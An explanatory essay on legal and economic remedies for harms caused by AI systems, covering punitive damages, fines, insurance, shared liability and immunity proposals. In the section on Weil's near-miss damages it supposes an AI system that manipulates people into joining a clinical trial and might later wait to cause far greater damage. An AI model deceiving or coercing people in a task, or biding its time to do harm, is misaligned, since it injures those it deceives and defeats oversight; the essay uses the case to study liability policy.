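Raising damages makes unsafe design less profitable when a company pays for too little of the harm its systems cause. Higher damages do much less if the company would owe the same amount however it designed the system, or if it has already run out of money. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed different remedies for each of these problems.

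| Fault | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| The company pays for too little of the harm | Easier claims, punitive damages, disgorgement, turnover-based fines |
| Paying doesn't change the design | Court-ordered redesign, suspension, withdrawal |
| The harm exceeds the company's assets | Punitive damages for near misses, compulsory insurance, liability shared among developers |

Sceptics of liability would instead protect companies from lawsuits in return for audits or disclosure, or pay victims from a fund.

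### Punitive damages and the Constitution

A legislature can make companies pay more in total by letting more victims collect, without increasing any award. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Iskandar Haykel (2025) points to American rules on shared fault. In four states and the District of Columbia, a victim who was even 1% to blame can recover nothing. Another 33 states bar victims who bear about half the blame or more. AI agents act on their users' instructions, so developers can often blame the user. If an agent misspent $10,000 after its user carelessly left it logged in to a bank account, and a jury split the blame equally between user and developer, the user would recover $5,000 in California and nothing in Alabama.

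Punitive damages can make up for the victims who still don't collect, but the Supreme Court restricts them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), State Farm had refused to settle a claim against a customer, who then faced a judgment of more than three times his coverage. He sued State Farm, and Utah's courts awarded $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. They relied partly on evidence that the company would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 such cases. Under Shavell's formula, a chance that small would justify total damages of $50 billion.

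The Supreme Court struck down the award by six votes to three. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that when compensatory damages are large, the limit may be a punitive award of the same size. The Utah court then cut the punitive damages to about $9 million.

If punitive damages are capped at nine times compensation, a company pays at most ten times the victim's loss, which restores the incentive to design safely only if at least 10% of victims collect. If the cap is one to one, at least half must collect. In a 2007 case about cigarettes, the Court added that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, although the multiplier is meant to account for those victims.

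That rule sensibly prevents repeated punishment for the same harm. Without it, if a chatbot injured 100 people and ten of them sued, each of the ten juries could punish the developer for all 100 injuries. A state that sues for a civil penalty on behalf of everyone can avoid this because it collects only once.

### Disgorgement and turnover-based fines

Disgorgement makes a company give up what it gained from its misconduct. The developer in the earlier example gained $105 million by skipping a safety test. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, disgorgement would cost it $52.5 million on average, so skipping the test would still be profitable. To remove that expected profit, a court would have to add a penalty of at least $105 million.

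It is also hard to say how much of a chatbot's profit comes from its unsafe features. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes avoided this problem by making companies delete models built with wrongly obtained data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. Deletion takes away future profits without anyone having to calculate past ones. But deleting a model that cost billions of dollars to train could be far out of proportion to the violation.

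A turnover-based fine doesn't require an estimate of the gain either. European competition law ties such fines more closely to the gain than a flat percentage would. The Commission starts with up to 30% of a company's annual sales of the products concerned and multiplies that by the number of years the violation lasted. It usually caps the total at 10% of worldwide turnover.

When fines are set as a share of revenue, a company with a large search or retail business may owe far more than a specialist developer for the same unsafe model. A developer worth billions of dollars but with no sales yet would face a maximum fine of €15 million under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers could raise that limit for developers that spend heavily on computing.

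### How more liability could reduce spending on safety

Larger payments could also backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Nikita Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers.

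A firm's cost per unit of output, before it pays for access, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider collects and k the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how useful the provider's data are for the firm's own task, and β measures how fast accidents fall as the data grow. The cost of accidents that more data would prevent depends on b. All other costs, including those of accidents that no amount of training would prevent, are in a.

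In the basic model, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer AI model, but it keeps only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. The firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each can win customers from the others by lowering its accident costs.

Tsoy then makes the provider liable too. This adds b′ to the cost of preventable accidents and a′ to the cost of unavoidable ones. Investment in safety now rises or falls with

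(1 − a − a′ − w)(b + b′),

where w is the cost of running the model and 1 is the most that any customer would pay for the product. Extra liability increases the second bracket, because safety training now prevents larger payments. It reduces the first bracket, because the business is less profitable.

Suppose the keenest customer would pay $100, and costs other than preventable accidents come to $50.

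| New liability per unit | First bracket × second bracket | Safety investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 × $4 = 200 | Starting level |
| $1 preventable, $5 unavoidable | $45 × $5 = 225 | Rises |
| $1 preventable, $15 unavoidable | $35 × $5 = 175 | Falls |

Investment falls in the last case because the firms sell less, so each improvement prevents fewer accidents. Lower sales also mean fewer accidents, so total harm doesn't necessarily rise. The result still gives some support to a negligence rule, under which a careful company doesn't pay for unavoidable accidents.

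If the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety doesn't change in the model, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. This result assumes that everyone can pay damages. If a firm can't, like the maker of the homework app, making the provider liable does change who has a reason to prevent accidents. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

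### Court-ordered redesign

A court can order a company to change a design and fine it for every day that it disobeys. If an unsafe feature earns $500,000 a day and the fine is $600,000 a day, the company loses $100,000 for each day it delays removing the feature. The court doesn't have to put a value on the harm, and the company can stop the fines only by complying.

But judges may order the wrong design change, and a detailed order can become outdated when the next model comes out. An order could instead require a result, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in no more than one in 10,000 test conversations. Someone outside the company would then have to run the tests.

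Auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, at factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

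*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He would also place independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

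### Suspension and withdrawal

A government can also take a product off the market, as California did with Cruise's driverless taxis. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

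Withdrawing AI models from the market, even briefly, can cost a developer as much as a very large fine. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion earns half of it from models it has to withdraw. In 19 days it would lose about $520 million in revenue, close to its maximum fine of $600 million under the EU's AI Act. It also wouldn't know how long the withdrawal would last, and customers might move to a rival permanently.

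A government could abuse this power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the export control while Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated his department's earlier break with the company (Fortune, 2026). The department and Anthropic had clashed over military use of its models. Even if the government had good safety reasons for the withdrawal, other developers could reasonably wonder whether a safer design would have prevented it. If they think it would not have, the withdrawal gives them a reason to stay on good terms with officials but little reason to make their models safer.

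Published reasons, a quick appeal to a court and clear conditions for returning to the market would reduce this problem. Regulators could also limit the loss to users by suspending one dangerous feature instead of the whole model.

### Punitive damages for near misses

None of these remedies gives a company enough reason to prevent harm too large for it to pay for. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens.

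He would start by applying strict liability to advanced AI, which courts apply to explosives and pet tigers. In a negligence case, courts usually look at how someone carried out an activity and seldom at whether they should have done it at all. After a car crash, for example, a court asks if the driver was speeding or texting, but not if the trip was worth the risk. A developer that ran all the standard tests might owe nothing, even if its engineers knew those tests were inadequate.

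Weil would then add punitive damages when an accident could easily have been much worse. He imagines a drug company using an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. A court can order compensation for those people, but the case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive and coerce people. A more capable system of this kind might wait for a chance to do far more damage. Weil would make the developer pay for having taken that risk.

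The earlier group has $500 billion to lose and a 1 in 500,000 chance each year of causing $50 trillion of harm. It can therefore expect to pay only $1 million a year, while the expected harm is $100 million a year. The table shows how much punitive damages for near misses could add to that payment.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Chance of a near miss per year | Punitive damages needed for each | Expected payment per year |
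|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 500 | $50bn | $100m |
| 100 | 1 in 5,000 | $500bn | $100m |
| 10 | 1 in 50,000 | $5tn, of which the group can pay $500bn | $10m |

Weil acknowledges that the proposal works only if near misses are common enough. If they are rare, he thinks governments may have to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

*State Farm* is a serious obstacle. If a near miss did $1 million of harm and the court could add only $9 million in punitive damages, the group's expected payment in the first row would fall from $100 million to $18,000 a year. The Supreme Court has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But that potential harm was to the plaintiff, whereas Weil's damages would mostly reflect danger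 to other people. Legislators might do better to create a civil penalty for near misses, which would face a different constitutional test.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that has never happened. And developers might learn to prevent or conceal the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A court could reduce that risk by awarding these damages only when the precaution that would have prevented the small accident would also help prevent a catastrophe.

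Another objection is that so much liability would hold back useful AI. Weil replies that it would do so only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down. This reply is less persuasive if much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer and its customers. If a model is worth $10 billion to society, earns its developer $2 billion and causes $3 billion of harm, full liability would lead the developer to withdraw it, even though society gains a net $7 billion. Taxpayer-funded subsidies for widely useful models could correct this.

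During the 2024 debate over a California safety bill, Anthropic told legislators that it favoured holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes over enforcement before any harm occurred. Weil objected that nobody can sue after human extinction. Anthropic's position has since shifted, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, now wants the government to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

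### What insurers cover

Insurance could pay for harm that exceeds a company's own assets, but insurers are cutting back coverage for AI. Many general liability policies used to cover AI by default because they didn't mention it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. Several large insurers wrote their own exclusions, and regulators had approved more than 80% of these forms. By September, the standard exclusion was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading to professional liability policies too, often without customers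 checking.

Specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors, data leaks and similar losses, with limits of up to $50 million, but leading developers need much more. According to EconoFact, OpenAI reportedly could not buy enough insurance for the lawsuits it might face, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Before its stock market launch, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

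Insurers have little past data for setting premiums. They also fear that many customers will claim at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a flaw in one model could cause losses at thousands of firms.

These gaps weaken Lior's argument that small developers could cope with strict liability by buying insurance. A small developer that can't get cover may have to sell itself to a company large enough to bear the risk.

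### When compulsory insurance reduces risk

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer does enough to counteract this, for instance by inspecting the company, charging it more for dangerous practices or refusing to cover it.

The subsidiary in the earlier example had $500 million in assets and skipped a $20 million safeguard against a $5 billion accident. If the law required it to insure against the full $5 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million without the safeguard and $25 million with it. The subsidiary would then install the safeguard, because doing so would save $55 million after the cost of the safeguard itself.

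This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place and charges less for it. The subsidiary would also need about $830 million of cover, on top of its own assets, before the safeguard paid for itself. A law that required only $50 million, the most that today's specialist policies offer, would not change its decision.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, since customers already put some pressure on companies to prevent ordinary product accidents. He would therefore require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks only. Ideally they would all use one specialised insurer, such as a mutual they owned together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because that would provide little outside scrutiny.

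Trout and Koyejo's report concedes that insurers and their customers sometimes find it more attractive to limit liability by hiring lawyers than by hiring engineers. A company may then hide what it learns about the cause of an accident, because a plaintiff could use those findings to prove negligence. The report cites evidence that this has happened in insurance against cyberattacks.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers settle major claims only after receiving a structured report on what went wrong. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to run an anonymous database for other incidents, like the one for aviation. In an encouraging precedent, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and building codes later incorporated its standards. One standard, for a device that detects dangerous electrical arcs,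 became part of the national electrical code in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements probably contributed.

AI changes much faster than electrical wiring, so an insurer that waits for years of claims before setting premiums will base them on models that no longer exist. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers run their own tests on the models, including by trying to make them fail.

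### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one leading developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, based on factors such as the computing power it used and its revenue from AI.

Suppose there are five equally risky developers with $500 billion each, and one causes $1.5 trillion of harm. It would pay $500 billion and the other four would pay $250 billion each. Now suppose the harm is $5 trillion and has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year. The developer responsible still has an expected liability of only $10 million a year, so it has no more reason to be careful than before. But the other four now have a combined expected liability of $40 million a year, so it would be worth spending up to that much each year to prevent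 the accident.

Developers might share safety tools, agree on common standards or pay for audits of one another. Friedman hopes this would also slow the race between them, because each developer would lose money if a rival took too many risks. Developers would need some access to rivals' secrets and perhaps an exemption from competition law.

Large developers could abuse such agreements by setting standards that newcomers can't afford to meet. A formula that charges small, low-risk developers very little would help with the payments, but a regulator might still have to approve the standards.

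Friedman also considers whether a developer would take more risks if its rivals had to pay for its mistakes. His main answer is that they should pay only after the developer has run out of money. The developer would then lose as much as it would have anyway, and the remaining cost would fall on rivals instead of victims, who are less able to stop its recklessness. A harder problem is that an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of all AI companies at once, so the other four might no longer have $500 billion each.

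The American nuclear industry already has a limited version of this arrangement. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, currently more than $150 million. The law also caps the industry's total liability. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, because operators have no financial reason to worry about harm above it.

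### Immunity in return for audits or disclosure

Some proposals would reduce liability to encourage safety, and Haykel describes two from 2025. A California bill, SB 813, would let private organisations licensed by the state's Attorney General audit and certify developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against lawsuits for injury and property damage. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when licensed professionals use them. To qualify, developers would have to publish details of how the products work and fail. The doctor or lawyer using the product would remain responsible.

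There is a good case for such a bargain. Developers protected from lawsuits would have less reason to hide their mistakes and could report them, as pilots do. A clear standard may also improve care more than the threat of large awards does, as Frakes and Jena found in American hospitals. Developers would also know in advance what they have to do.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, doubts that society should rely on liability for AI. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he compares lawsuits to a casino in which a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums. He points out that rocket launches, COVID vaccines and social media all developed with some protection from lawsuits, and he fears that broad liability could halt software innovation. He also thinks liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses.

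Ball suggests two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for immunity or firm limits on liability. Alternatively, companies or an independent body could set best practices, and developers that followed them would be safe from lawsuits. Developers that didn't could still sell their products but would bear the legal risk, so a start-up could still try a better idea.

Ball also sketches a more ambitious system in which AI programs negotiate a contract for each business use, dividing the risk between developer and customer. A florist might get generous protection from the developer, and a hospital much less. Bystanders sign no contract, so lawmakers would have to make sure the terms provided for them. He accepts that this system wouldn't handle catastrophes well.

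With immunity, a developer's incentive to design safely depends on the quality of the certification standard. In the earlier chatbot example, a developer with full immunity would save $40 million by leaving out the safeguard, unless its certificate required one. Haykel warns that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards, that an audit could be out of date within weeks, and that the most reckless developers might never apply for certification. The Attorney General might also lack the expertise to recognise a bad certifier.

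A more cautious bargain would protect certified developers only from punitive damages, or require people harmed by certified products to prove negligence while people harmed by uncertified products could rely on strict liability. Developers would still have a reason to be audited and to fix dangers the auditor missed.

### No-fault compensation

A fund can pay victims without proof that anyone was careless. Haykel calls this approach a "net". Its main attraction is speed, because a family could receive help within months instead of waiting years for a trial. Much less of the money would go to lawyers.

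The United States has had such a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988. Congress created it after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose pays for it, and injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. They don't have to prove fault, but they usually have to show that the vaccine caused the injury, unless the injury is on an official list. Causation would be at least as hard to show for a fund that covered psychosis or suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

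A levy that rose with the number of claims against each developer would give developers a reason to improve their products, unlike a flat tax on every AI user. American workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work regardless of fault, charges larger employers partly according to their own claims records. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

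A fund that replaced lawsuits would also uncover less information. If it ignored fault, its administrators would have little reason to look for evidence like the crash data that the plaintiffs recovered in the *Benavides* case. Lawmakers could require developers to hand over conversation logs with every claim and publish what the claims had in common.

They could also let families refuse the fund's money and sue, as the vaccine programme does. Which claims families could bring would matter a great deal for unsafe products. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that people who leave the vaccine programme still can't sue a manufacturer over a vaccine's design.
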